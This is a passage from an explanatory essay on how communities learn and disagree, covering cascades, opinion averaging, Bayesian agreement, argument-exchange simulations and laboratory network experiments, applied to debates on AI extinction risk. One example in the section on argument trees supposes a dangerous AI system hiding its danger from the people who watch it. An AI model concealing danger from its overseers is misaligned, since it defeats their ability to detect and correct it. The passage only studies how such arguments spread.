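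In Abhijit Banerjee's model, also from 1992, people can choose any number between 0 and 1, and wrong cascades still occur. People are rewarded only if they choose exactly the right number. Someone who thinks a predecessor may have found it gains nothing by moving slightly towards her own clue, so she copies the predecessor's number exactly.

All of these results assume that people know how reliable each other's clues are. When experimenters tell laboratory groups this, the groups mostly fall into cascades, though not exactly as the theory predicts. Nobody can tell participants in the AI debate how reliable each other's private evidence is.

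### Averaging opinions

People usually talk more than once, and in both directions. Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In each round, every person replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she listens to. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this averaging leads a large group to the truth.

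In a star network of five people, one person, the hub, is linked to each of the other four, who have no other links. Each person gives equal weight to her own opinion and to the opinion of everyone she is linked to, so the hub averages five opinions and each of the others averages two. The hub starts with a credence of 0.9 in the existential claim, and the other four start at 0.1.

| Round | Hub | Each of the others |
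|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

They settle at about 0.41, while the plain average of the five starting credences is 0.26. The reason is that one quantity never changes: five times the hub's credence plus twice the sum of the others'. After a round, five times the hub's new credence is the sum of all the old ones. Twice each other person's new credence is her old one plus the hub's. Added together, these come to five times the hub's old credence plus twice the others', as before. Once everyone agrees, the weights 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2 add up to 13, so the final credence is

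(5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 13 = 0.41

The hub has 5/13 of the influence and each of the others has 2/13. In any network where attention is mutual and people weight their contacts equally, a person's share of influence is her number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's number of contacts. People count as their own contacts if they give weight to their own opinions.

Some weight on one's own opinion also matters because without it opinions may never settle. If the hub listened only to the others, and they listened only to the hub, the hub would move to 0.1 and the others to 0.9, and they would keep swapping opinions forever.

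### When averaging finds the truth

Golub and Jackson assume that each person's starting opinion equals a true value plus an error, and that the errors are independent and average zero. A group that repeatedly averages its members' opinions then gets arbitrarily close to the truth as it grows if, and only if, its most influential member's share of influence shrinks towards zero.

A ring and a complete network both pass this test because everyone in them has equal influence. Both settle on the plain average of the initial opinions, though the ring takes longer. Density affects only speed here, whereas in Zollman's bandit model it affects reliability. A star fails at any size because the hub keeps about a third of the influence, even with a million people, so about a third of that person's error carries into the final answer.

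Pooling also fails when a small group gets attention from everybody, directly or through others, but pays little attention in return, or when a small group listens mainly to its own members. These patterns resemble what Transformer, and Ahmed and colleagues, describe in the community that studies AI extinction risk. Transformer proposes more contact with outsiders, which is the right remedy in this model. The close-knit community's problem would then be unequal attention, and cutting links at random would not solve it.

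Golub and Jackson contrast their model with Bala and Goyal's, in which people see the results of each other's choices. In that model, one stubborn believer in a good option is enough for it to spread, because her neighbours see that it works and copy her, and their neighbours copy them. In Golub and Jackson's model, people only average their opinions, so a person who knows the truth has no results to show the others, and her opinion counts only in proportion to her influence.

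Unequal influence does no harm if it matches differences in reliability. In the star of five, the hub has two and a half times the influence of each other person. That weighting is best if the variance of the hub's error is 40% of the variance of each other person's error. Zollman notes that in pooling models, networks are most reliable when better-informed people have more links. But a community can only arrange this if it knows who is better informed. Meteorologists can find out by comparing their colleagues' forecasts with the weather, whereas nobody has a record of correct and incorrect predictions of human extinction.

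Golub and Jackson's theorem also needs a quantity that people can both overestimate and underestimate. The existential claim is either true or false. If it is true, its value is 1, and credences can average 1 only if everybody is certain. Averaging therefore brings even a large group to its average credence rather than to the truth. That average may be a sensible summary of what people think, but it is only as good as their evidence. The theorem better fits questions with a numerical answer, such as how many years will pass before AI systems can do a certain job.

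It also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, but many people have none about AI risk until they hear someone else's. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to include them. An informed person's opinion then counts roughly in proportion to the part of the network that is closer to her than to any other informed person, with well-connected people in that part counting for more. The final consensus can reflect only a fraction of the evidence, even in networks that would have used all of it if everyone had started informed. If someone raises the subject with a large audience that has never considered it, her opinion gets that audience's weight in the consensus.

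Averaging also doesn't lead to agreement if people ignore opinions too far from their own, as in the "bounded confidence" model that Zollman describes. If everyone in the star ignored opinions more than 0.3 away, the hub would stay at 0.9 and the others at 0.1.

### One argument heard ten times

Suppose ten people report 25% credence in the existential claim, and all of them started at 10%. Each must have come across evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/3. An eleventh person, who also started at 10% and has no evidence of her own, wants to know what to conclude from their reports.

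If all ten heard the same argument, she should raise her credence to 25%. If they heard ten independent arguments, she would hear the same reports but should multiply her odds by 3 ten times, a factor of 59,049, which would put her credence above 99.9%.

| Independent arguments behind the ten reports | Credence she should have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

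Averaging gives her 25% in every row, which is right only if there was a single argument. If she counts each report as a separate argument she gets 99.98%, which would require ten different arguments. If most of the ten people read the same book, counting them separately is the worse mistake. In Kestin and Soares's study of a Harvard event, the newcomers who raised their estimates afterwards had all heard the same talk and conversation, so an outsider should not count each of them as separate evidence.

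Double counting also happens in the averaging model, though it can never move anyone's opinion outside the range of the starting opinions. In the star, the hub's opinion reaches the four others, who pass part of it back in the next round, and the hub counts it as new information. As a result, the hub has 5/13 of the influence instead of 1/5.

A perfectly rational listener could avoid both errors, but according to Zollman, she would need probabilities for everything each person might know and say, and also for every possible network if she isn't sure who talks to whom. An ordinary listener would find it simpler to ask people for their arguments instead of their numerical estimates and count each argument once, though she would still have to notice when two arguments share a premise.

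### Agreement without outcomes

People who know each other's sources and report honestly may be able to reach agreement without observing any outcome. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their current credences in some claim, those credences must be equal, even if the two have different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

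Aumann did not describe how the two people would reach agreement, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis did in 1982. If the people take turns announcing their credences, and each revises after every announcement, they reach the same credence after finitely many rounds, provided each could have learned only finitely many things.

Suppose Ann and Bo both start at 10%. Ann finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and goes to 25%. Bo finds independent evidence with a ratio of one third and goes to about 4%. When Ann announces 25%, Bo works out that her ratio was 3, which cancels his own, and he returns to 10%. He announces this, and Ann works out his ratio in the same way and also returns to 10%. If Bo's evidence had also had a ratio of 3, both would have been at 25% before talking and 50% afterward.

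People can also agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose somebody tosses two coins, Ann sees the first and Bo sees the second, and the claim is that the coins match. Ann's credence is 50% whichever side she sees, and so is Bo's. When they announce their credences, they agree but learn nothing from each other, although they would both know the answer if they had told each other what they saw. A specialist in machine learning and a specialist in government could be in a similar position about AI, if the danger depends on the combination of what each of them knows.

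Neither theorem requires anyone to observe whether the claim is true. Both require honest announcements, a common prior, and some knowledge of what the other person could have learned. The common prior is the hardest condition to meet for the existential claim. In the forum discussion of slot machines, one participant's reasoning implied a starting credence of about 2%, and another thought 50% might be reasonable. If both accept an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, they move to about 6% and 75%, and their odds still differ by a factor of 49. Some economists hold that people with the same information ought to have the same credence, so any difference should come from something one of them has seen and the other hasn't. It is hard to say what that would be for a kind of event with no track record. The lasting disagreement among forecasters about AI extinction is therefore not enough to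 show that some of them are irrational or insincere.

### Endless evidence that people read differently

In a bandit model with visible results, different priors matter less and less as evidence accumulates. Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that this depends on people knowing how to interpret the evidence. In their model, two people watch the same endless series of signals, but neither is sure how often each signal would appear if the claim were true or if it were false.

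Suppose the signals are news reports about AI, each either alarming or reassuring. If both people knew that 60% of reports would be alarming if the existential claim were true and 40% if it were false, each alarming report would multiply their odds on the claim by 1.5 and each reassuring one by two thirds. If 60 of 100 reports were alarming, the surplus of 20 would multiply the odds by more than 3,000, taking someone who started at 10% above 99%.

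Now suppose they aren't sure of those percentages. Ann thinks the share of alarming reports is either 60% or 40%, and she gives 60% a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bo gives it 0.4 and 0.6 instead, because he thinks that journalists and researchers mostly find what they look for, and that alarm may even help people prevent a disaster. After enough reports, both are certain that the share is 60%. Ann thinks this share is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her belief in the claim rises from 10% to 31%. Bo thinks it is only two thirds as likely, so his falls from 10% to 7%. Further reports only confirm the share, so neither belief changes again.

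Ann and Bo began with the same credence in the claim, saw the same data and interpreted them consistently, and ended up further apart. If Bo had shared Ann's probabilities, they would have agreed on 31%, but even then they could not have learned from an endless series of reports whether the claim was true. Acemoglu and his co-authors also showed that a little uncertainty about the signals can leave a large disagreement, depending on how people distribute that uncertainty.

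What people can learn from proxy tests is limited for the same reason, since more data cannot settle how to interpret the data. The result of Acemoglu and his co-authors does not depend on observing outcomes, so it applies unchanged to untestable risks.

### Sharing theories and sharing support for them

People who disagree in this way might do better to discuss their interpretations as well as their conclusions. In Hallgren and colleagues' combustion model, agents can share their predictions, how strongly they favour each theory, or both.

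In one experiment with 24 agents in a complete network, the solids again stopped losing mass and began to gain it after 80 rounds. But only four agents saw the change clearly, and the other twenty gave the new measurements very little weight. When agents shared their support, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When agents shared only predictions, the twenty predicted somewhat better than they did without communication but moved to the oxygen theory even more slowly.

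The rule for updating support explains how the four could persuade the twenty, and whether they could have done so without observations. Taking support as log odds, the logarithm of the odds on the oxygen theory against phlogiston, an agent's new support is

(1 − α) × her log odds + α × the weighted average of everyone's log odds + s

α (0.02 in the experiments) sets how much attention she gives to other people's support, and s measures how much better the oxygen theory predicted her latest observation than the phlogiston theory did. In each round the four informed agents gained a positive s, and the others received a share of it.

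With no observations, there is nothing for either theory to predict, so s is zero. Only the first two terms remain, and sharing support amounts to repeatedly averaging log odds. Sharing predictions cannot change anyone's support, because predictions enter the rule only through s. Four agents at 0.9 and twenty at 0.1 would settle at about 19%, and the four could not persuade the others even if they were right. People who trade conditional predictions about AI may come to understand each other's theories very well, but under this rule those predictions give them no reason to change which theory they favour until something happens that the theories predict differently.

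Hallgren and colleagues' rule averages log odds, while DeGroot's averages credences. In the star of five, the hub's influence is 5/13 under both rules, but the group settles at 38% under Hallgren and colleagues' rule and 41% under DeGroot's. One advantage of averaging log odds is that when everyone receives the same new evidence, it doesn't matter whether they average before or after updating on it. Two people at 10% and 90% who average their credences and then hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 end up at 75%. If they hear the argument first and then average, they end up at 61%. If they average log odds, they end up at 75% in either order.

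The disadvantage of averaging log odds is that extreme credences strongly affect the result. If four people put the existential claim at 10% and a fifth puts it at one in a million, the average credence is 8%, but averaging their log odds gives about 1%. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning about flawed arguments, the fifth person's figure may deserve little weight. Weather forecasters could keep records to see which rule did better, but for the existential claim people have to choose between 8% and 1% on general grounds.

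## Simulated communities that exchange arguments

People who average their credences, by either rule, never learn why the others hold theirs, but in most disputes people give reasons. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents NormAN, short for Normative Argument Exchange across Networks, a simulation in which agents pass reasons to each other one at a time. The agents never see whether the claim they are discussing is true, so NormAN suits the existential claim better than a bandit model does. An agent can also pass on a particular fact that counts against the claim, whereas a pooling agent could only report a credence, such as 8%.

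### How NormAN works

The modeller begins with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. One network that comes with NormAN is a textbook example about a patient who may have lung cancer. The claim is that she has it, and the possible evidence includes whether she smokes, has visited Asia recently, has bronchitis, is short of breath, or has a positive chest X-ray. A run goes like this:

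1. The modeller decides whether the claim is true, or lets chance decide.
2. The program makes each piece of evidence true or false at random, using its probability given the truth about the claim. If 20% of lung cancer patients have bronchitis, a patient with lung cancer will have it in 20% of runs.
3. The resulting list is the argument pool, which stays the same for the rest of the run.
4. Every agent starts with the base rate of the claim as her credence, and may draw pieces of evidence from the pool up to a limit.
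5. In each round, agents whose credence has moved far enough from the base rate may pass one piece of evidence to everyone they have a link to.
6. An agent who receives a new piece works out her credence again from all the evidence she holds. If she already had it, nothing changes.

The same variable can support either side. If the patient smokes, that is an argument for lung cancer, and if she doesn't, that is an argument against it.

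Step 6 prevents double counting. In Laputa, an earlier simulation by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, agents tell each other only whether they think the claim is true, and they come to trust those who agree with them. Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization*, point out that these agents can't tell when two reports rest on the same evidence. They count that evidence twice and soon become almost certain, often splitting into two opposing camps. NormAN avoids this because the program labels every piece of evidence.

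All the agents also use the correct network, the one that produced the evidence, so they disagree only when they have heard different evidence. Doctors could perhaps agree on such a network for lung cancer, but nobody has one for the existential claim. Assaad and colleagues note that when people interpret the same evidence through different networks, their credences can diverge, as Ann's and Bo's did after the news reports.

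### Groups that become more extreme

Groups tend to come out of a discussion with a stronger version of the view they already leaned towards. Psychologists have studied this tendency for about six decades and have found it in mock juries and citizens' debates, among other settings, though not in every group. Some attribute it to people's wish to fit in. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur suggest that a group leans one way because its members know more or better arguments on that side, and discussion spreads those arguments.

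The second explanation doesn't require anyone to reason badly. Suppose a pool contains three arguments for a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and one against it with a ratio of 1/2. Eight people start at 50%, and each argument is known to a separate pair of them. This puts six people at 67% and two at 33%, an average of 58%. If they share all their arguments, their odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 4, and everyone ends at 80%. That is higher than anyone's credence before the discussion, so averaging could not have produced it.

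Assaad and colleagues looked for this in a world with six possible pieces of evidence. Three favour the claim when they are true, and the other three count equally strongly against it. They compared the agents' average credence just after they drew their evidence with the average after 25 rounds of discussion, over 800 runs. Groups usually moved further in the direction they first leaned, whether for or against the claim. The shift was sharper in larger groups (they tried 10, 50, 100 and 500 agents), because more of the evidence entered the discussion early. It was weaker in "small-world" networks, where most links are local and arguments take longer to spread. The lung cancer network showed the same pattern.

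Pools of arguments still end up lopsided when the number of possible arguments is equal on each side. When a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it, and chance adds to the imbalance. The agents' first draws reflect the pool's lean, and they see more of the pool as they talk.

When people hold different parts of a lopsided body of evidence, discussing it is likely to shift their views toward the side it favors. A group that grows more worried about AI through discussion, or more dismissive, has therefore not necessarily fallen into groupthink. Whether the shift brings the group closer to the truth depends on how well its combined evidence reflects the actual risk.

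### Where the pool stops

If everyone learns every argument, and the arguments are independent, each person's final odds are

starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the likelihood ratios of the n arguments in the pool. There are n factors and no more. In a bandit model, each new round of trials adds another factor, for as long as somebody keeps testing.

Suppose a pool contains two arguments for a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and three against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all five ends with odds of 9/8, or about 53%, whether the claim is true or false. Adding agents, links or years of discussion doesn't change this figure. Zollman's researchers could get stuck on a wrong belief because they stopped collecting evidence, but here everyone already has all the available evidence.

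The pool of evidence can also be misleading. If it has five independent pieces, each with a two-thirds chance of pointing towards the truth, there is about a 21% chance that most of them point the wrong way. With 25 pieces, that falls to about 4%. A bandit community recovers from an unlucky batch of evidence if it keeps testing, but a NormAN community that has shared everything never corrects the pool's error.

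In Assaad and Hahn's simulations, agents who exchanged arguments could all agree and still not learn that a true claim was true. The simulations placed 50 agents in a ring and varied how many neighbours each had, from none to 48. The claim was always true. The pool held ten pieces of evidence, and a single piece could move an undecided agent's credence to anywhere between 10% and 90%. In the most balanced pool the two sides cancelled exactly, and the other pools supported the claim at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%. Ten agents started with one piece each and the rest with none. When agents passed on a random piece, or usually passed on the latest one they had heard, every run on a connected network ended with all 50 agents at exactly the credence the pool supported, which was 50% for the balanced pool.

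Assaad and Hahn first made the claim and the evidence always true, which doesn't match the probabilities that the agents use. They found the same pattern when they reran everything in worlds that did match those probabilities.

People in real debates can also think of new arguments. *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* lists this as difficult to represent in symbolic models, which, like NormAN, don't use ordinary language. A new argument or proxy test moves the limit but doesn't remove it. If someone finds an argument against the claim with a ratio of 1/3, the community at 53% falls to 27% and stops there. A community can't schedule a decisive idea about AI the way it can schedule trials of a treatment.

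### Passing on only one side

In the simulations where everyone ended up agreeing, agents eventually shared everything they knew. People arguing for a position tend to leave out points against it, which can change the result even if they are all honest and listen to each other.

Suppose five people each know one of the arguments in the pool above. They take turns speaking to the whole group, and each passes on only arguments for the side she currently favours.

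| | At the start | If everyone shares everything | If someone with an argument for the claim speaks first | If two people with arguments against it speak first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two who know an argument for the claim | 75% | 53% | 90% | 27% |
| The three who know an argument against it | 33% | 53% | 82% | 11% |

When an argument for the claim comes first, the three people who know an argument against it go from 33% to 60% confidence in the claim. They now favour it, so they keep their own arguments to themselves. The second argument for the claim then takes them to 82% and the others to 90%. A newcomer who started at 50% and heard only from this group would also reach 90%. If two arguments against the claim come first, the people who know the arguments for it fall to 43% and also keep their arguments to themselves.

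If the five speak in random order, the group's confidence rises like this 40% of the time and falls 30% of the time. Otherwise, the direction depends on who speaks next. As in an information cascade, early speakers determine what the others reveal, but here the others withhold reasons rather than private clues. If the claim is true, the group at 90% is closer to the truth than a group that shared everything, but only by luck.

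NormAN's version of this is stricter. Under its "impact" rule, an agent shares only the piece of evidence that best supports her current side. Assaad and colleagues tested it with 50 agents in a complete network, where each began with one piece of evidence and had an even chance of speaking in each round. The claim had a base rate of about 30%. When agents shared evidence at random, they all reached the same credence. They also did when they favoured recent arguments, but more slowly, and particular arguments became popular and faded in waves. Under the impact rule, the agents formed two groups that each repeated their own best arguments. Weaker arguments dropped out of circulation, and credences stayed scattered.

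Assaad and Hahn tested the impact rule on their ring too. The split was widest when each agent had only two neighbours and the pool was balanced, with credences covering about nine-tenths of the scale. It almost vanished when nearly every agent was linked to every other and the evidence was strong. Assaad and Hahn argue that the rule can be reasonable, because speaking and listening take time and people naturally give their best argument first. Someone with five minutes to talk about AI risk will probably start with her best argument, but her listeners would need to hear several speakers from both sides to get a fair idea of the pool.

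Another setting in NormAN can silence the most balanced agents, because it lets agents speak only if their credence is far enough from the base rate. With a base rate of 50% and a threshold of 10%, anyone between 45% and 55% stays silent. In the five-argument example, a person who had heard every argument would be at 53% and stay silent, while people who had heard fewer would go on talking.

### When people forget arguments or ignore them

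Other modellers produce lasting division by limiting how much people remember. *Argumentative Agent-Based Models* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and gives a central place to a model that Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache published in 2013. In that model, every argument counts equally for or against a proposal, and an agent's opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, is the average of the arguments she remembers. She can remember only a fixed number and forgets the oldest when she learns a new one. She talks mostly with agents whose opinions are close to hers.

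Suppose an agent can remember five arguments and holds four for the proposal and one against, so her opinion is 0.6. A like-minded friend gives her another argument for it. If the argument against was her oldest, she forgets it, and her opinion rises to 1. In one simulation, 100 agents who could each remember ten arguments began with an opinion of 0, and the pool held 30 arguments on each side. After 30,000 steps, they had divided into two camps at opposite ends of the scale. Mäs and Flache also ran an experiment with people, whose opinions moved apart when they exchanged arguments but not when they exchanged only opinions.

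Once every member of a camp has forgotten an argument, the camp can regain it only from outside. This is similar to the point in a bandit model when the last tester gives up. If agents never forgot, those who still occasionally met the other camp would eventually know all 60 arguments and return to 0.

In a version by Liu and colleagues, biased agents disregard some of the new arguments they hear. They proved that each agent's opinion then goes to one of two extremes, whatever the network. In their simulations, better-connected communities and agents with longer memories polarized less. They measured polarization by how evenly agents divided between the two extremes, so a lower figure may mean that nearly everyone went to the same one. Nothing in the model makes either side right.

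Whether contact between opposing groups helps depends on why they disagree. Mäs and Bischofberger compared the argument model with one in which people move away from anyone whose opinion differs a lot from theirs. When people interacted more with others like themselves, polarization became more likely in the argument model and less likely in the moving-away model. More contact between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics should help if they disagree because each side hasn't heard the other's arguments, but it might make things worse if they mainly dislike each other.

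In a model by Banisch and Olbrich, one argument can bear on two issues, and agents talk mostly with others who think like them. The community becomes highly polarized when arguments on one issue are regularly also arguments on the other, and it reaches consensus when this link is weak. People who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms are in effect linking the two issues, so that each argument for one concern counts against the other. Judging by the model, this would make agreement harder to reach.

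### Whether convinced people stop looking

A sparse network can help in Zollman's model by keeping some agents testing for longer. When people exchange arguments, the closest counterpart to giving up testing would be to stop looking for counterarguments once they feel sure. A sparser network might then help by keeping some people unsure, so that they continue looking.

NormAN's first version doesn't include this mechanism. How often an agent looks for evidence depends on a fixed setting and on how many draws she has left, and a convinced agent looks as often as an undecided one. Less communication only delays the result when agents share everything, but it makes the division worse when they share their best argument. In the models with forgetting and bias, more contact generally reduces polarization, so they don't support the idea either.

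A model by AnneMarie Borg, Daniel Frey, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, from 2017 and 2018, comes closer. Its agents are scientists who explore rival theories. Each theory is a tree of arguments, and its arguments can attack those in other trees. The scientists work on the theory that looks best to them, so what they find depends on what they believe, as in a bandit model. They tell their neighbours about the arguments and attacks they have found, and judge each theory by how well its arguments stand up to attack.

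For example, one theory may contain an argument that people would notice a dangerous AI system in time. An attack on this argument is that the system would hide the danger, and a reply to the attack is that researchers can detect the hiding. Someone who knows only the first argument accepts it, someone who has also heard the attack rejects it, and someone who knows all three accepts it. A scientist who has heard only part of the exchange can therefore wrongly accept or reject an argument, and a better-connected scientist is less likely to miss the reply. In these simulations, more communication generally helped the scientists find the best theory, which is the opposite of the Zollman effect.

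Assaad and colleagues object that the shape of such a map is arbitrary, so it is hard to say how far the results apply elsewhere. They also note that the simulated scientists do not assign credences to particular claims. The model is therefore better evidence about which theory a community will work on than about how worried people should be.

Adding a stopping rule to the five-argument example does produce something like the Zollman effect. Suppose ten people start at 50% and stop looking for arguments once they are at least 90% sure either way. They find one argument at a time and share each with everyone. There is a one in ten chance that the first two arguments they find are the two for the claim. Everyone is then at 90%, so the search ends and nobody finds the three arguments against the claim.

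If the ten search separately, each has the same one in ten chance of stopping early, so on average one does and the other nine find the whole pool. When they later share what they found, the tenth hears the arguments against the claim and joins the rest at 53%. The chance that all ten stop early is one in ten billion. Separate searching protects them here only because they tell each other everything afterwards and the convinced one still listens.

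The protection matters only if arguments turn up slowly. If ten people in constant contact each found an argument in the first round, the chance that none of them found one against the claim would be about one in 10,000. Separation would then have almost no advantage, as in bandit models with large communities or plentiful data. Arguments about AI extinction probably arrive slowly enough for the protection to matter, at least on the sceptical side, where Swoboda and colleagues found little rigorous academic work. The case for thinner communication therefore depends on a rule about when people stop searching, which none of the simulations here has tested.

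### People who leave the discussion

*Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of "argument": a reason, a chain from premises to a conclusion, and a move in a debate. The first version of NormAN deals mainly with reasons. The 2025 paper includes a small simulation of how exchanges in a debate affect which arguments spread. The case for AI catastrophe is usually a chain, and people who hear it over weeks or years can stop listening before the conclusion.

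The forum post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes an essay on how arguments for an unusual claim filter a community. People who find the first round of arguments unconvincing lose interest. The others raise objections, hear replies, and either leave or go on to the next round. In the essay's account, how convincing an argument seems is its true strength plus a random error. People whose errors favour the argument are more likely to stay, so those who reach the end have, on average, overrated every step.

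Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual case for AI risk in about five steps. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first step, and 60% of those who hear each step accept it.

| Step | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

Although 922 of the original 1,000 people rejected the case at some step, the 78 who accept all of it are the most likely to write, organise and recruit. They can truthfully say that most people who heard the whole case agree with it, since 78 of the 130 who reached the last step did. They can also say that every sceptic rejects a step that most people accept. For example, all 216 people who got past the third step think that someone who left at the second did so for a mistaken reason.

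The 78 agree because everyone who disagreed has left. They would agree whether or not the claim was true, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The share of people who stay could be evidence. If 70% of people accepted each step of a sound case and 60% accepted each step of an unsound one, 168 of the 1,000 would stay for the sound case and 78 for the unsound one. Using this evidence requires counting the people who left, which communities rarely do. In practice, people who accept one step are probably more inclined to accept the next, so more than 8% would remain.

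People may also leave because they didn't understand the arguments. The forum post adds that in fields where a few very able people do most of the work, outsiders have trouble telling a small group that is right from one misled by this filter. Circles that dismiss AI risk can form in the same way, from people who found each reply to the worriers convincing.

The filter also removes arguments, even from a community whose members share everything. Suppose many people each hear one argument at random from the five in the pool. Two in five hear an argument for the claim and go to 75%, and the others hear one against it and go to 33%. If the people at 33% decide the subject isn't worth their time, those who remain know only the two arguments for the claim. Once they share both, they all reach 90%. According to the essay, most people chosen at random would not be persuaded if they had to hear all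 the arguments. In this example, hearing all five would bring everyone to 53%.

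## Laboratory experiments with and without feedback

A modeller can make simulated people forget arguments or stop looking for them, but only experiments can show how real people behave when they depend on one another for information. Psychologists and economists have put volunteers into small networks, usually on computers that show each person only her contacts' answers. In some experiments, participants see a score after every attempt and can try again, much as in a bandit model. In others, they answer, see other people's answers and revise their own without learning who is right.

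### Searching with a visible score

In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2005), 112 groups of 5 to 18 Indiana University undergraduates guessed numbers between 0 and 100 for course credit. A hidden curve gave each number a score of up to 50, and the computer added a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Players had 15 rounds to collect points, and after each round they saw their network neighbours' guesses and scores. Some curves had a single peak, and others had three, one of them somewhat higher than the rest.

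The experimenters compared a complete network with three sparse ones that had about 1.3 links per person. The "small-world" network was a ring with a few long shortcuts, the lattice was a ring with a few extra short links, and the random network had no spatial order. The table gives the average share of players at or near the highest peak.

| Network | Curve with one peak | Curve with three peaks |
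|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82% | 53% |
| Small-world | 80% | 67% |
| Random | 77% | 40% |
| Lattice | 66% | 43% |

With one peak, performance depended on how fast news travelled, which was slowest in the lattice. With three peaks, the small-world groups did best, and their first player reached the highest peak after about 3.5 rounds, compared with 5.1 in the complete network. Having few links was no advantage in itself, since the lattice and the random network had as few as the small-world network and did worse than the complete one. The journal version, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), concludes more generally that local cliques help when a problem needs broad exploration and long-range links help when it doesn't. In one of its experiments, group members also tended to gather on the same solution even when another was equally good.

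Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got a different result. Groups of 16 players, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, Mechanical Turk, searched a desert map for hidden oil fields over 15 rounds. In 232 games, spread across eight networks, each player could see every round where three others had drilled and what they had earned. In another 24 games, everyone searched alone. Connected groups did better than lone searchers, and networks that spread information quickly did better than those that spread it slowly, although the map had features that theorists had expected to favour slow networks.

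Each of the eight networks gave its 16 players three contacts apiece, which makes 24 links, whereas a complete network of 16 has 120. The experiment therefore compared arrangements of the same number of links and did not test whether fewer links help. The players were also a small, practised group, since 130 people filled all the places and played more than 30 games each on average. Players benefited individually from copying, but the group benefited when they explored. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, found that experienced players explored more in the early rounds and then stopped more abruptly.

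In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) designed a task in which early choices were hard to undo. They paid 144 students in Montpellier €5 for coming, plus €5 to €30 depending on their scores. The students worked in groups of six to make a remedy for an imaginary virus, and each student mixed three ingredients at a time, 72 times. Two mixtures unlocked new ingredients, and each opened its own line of improvement. To get beyond a certain point, a group needed the third-level ingredient from both lines.

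In half of the groups, all six members saw each other's mixtures and scores from the beginning. The other groups spent the first 36 trials as three isolated pairs, after which members took turns visiting another pair for three trials. None of the 12 fully connected groups found both third-level ingredients, but seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but on average they had made their best remedy by trial 35. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone in a fully connected group was soon working on the same line of ingredients.

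Isolation helps only if the isolated pairs take different lines. If each pair were equally likely to take either line, all three pairs would take the same one in a quarter of the twelve groups on average. Three groups did fail because all their pairs took the same line.

Derex and Boyd think the oil map gave a different result because a player stuck on a low peak could move anywhere on the map in one turn. In their own task, a player who had developed one line lost points by starting on the other, so the best-informed groups had the least reason to switch.

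Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, moved closer to real research. They recruited people through online advertisements for a data-science competition and ran it as eight pairs of teams. Both teams in a pair had the same problem, but information spread quickly through one team's network and slowly through the other's. They report that the slow network won all eight times, both on the best solution found and on the average quality of members' solutions. If the networks were equally good, the slow one would win all eight times with a probability of 1 in 256. They also criticize earlier experiments for giving participants signals that didn't clearly separate popular solutions from good ones.

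That complaint may explain part of the conflict. In simulations, *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that slow networks do better when people copy the contact with the highest payoff, and fast ones do better when people copy whatever is most common among their contacts. The simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) separate copying from working together. Groups often did worse than people working alone when their members only copied. Dense networks did best when members mostly combined their different skills on a solution.

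All four tasks are landscape problems, not bandit problems. The bandit experiments that Zollman cites tested people choosing alone, and he warns against applying them uncritically to groups. The laboratory evidence for the Zollman effect is therefore indirect. It supports the mechanism behind the effect, that early agreement can stop a search too soon, but not fewer links as a general remedy.

### Estimating without a score

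Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested information cascades in 1997. Participants received private clues, announced their verdicts in turn, and earned money if their verdict was right. According to Zollman, this experiment and its successors largely confirm the theory's prediction that groups fail to use all the information their members hold. Individuals depart from the theory more often. Some follow their own clue when they ought to copy earlier participants, which helps the people after them.

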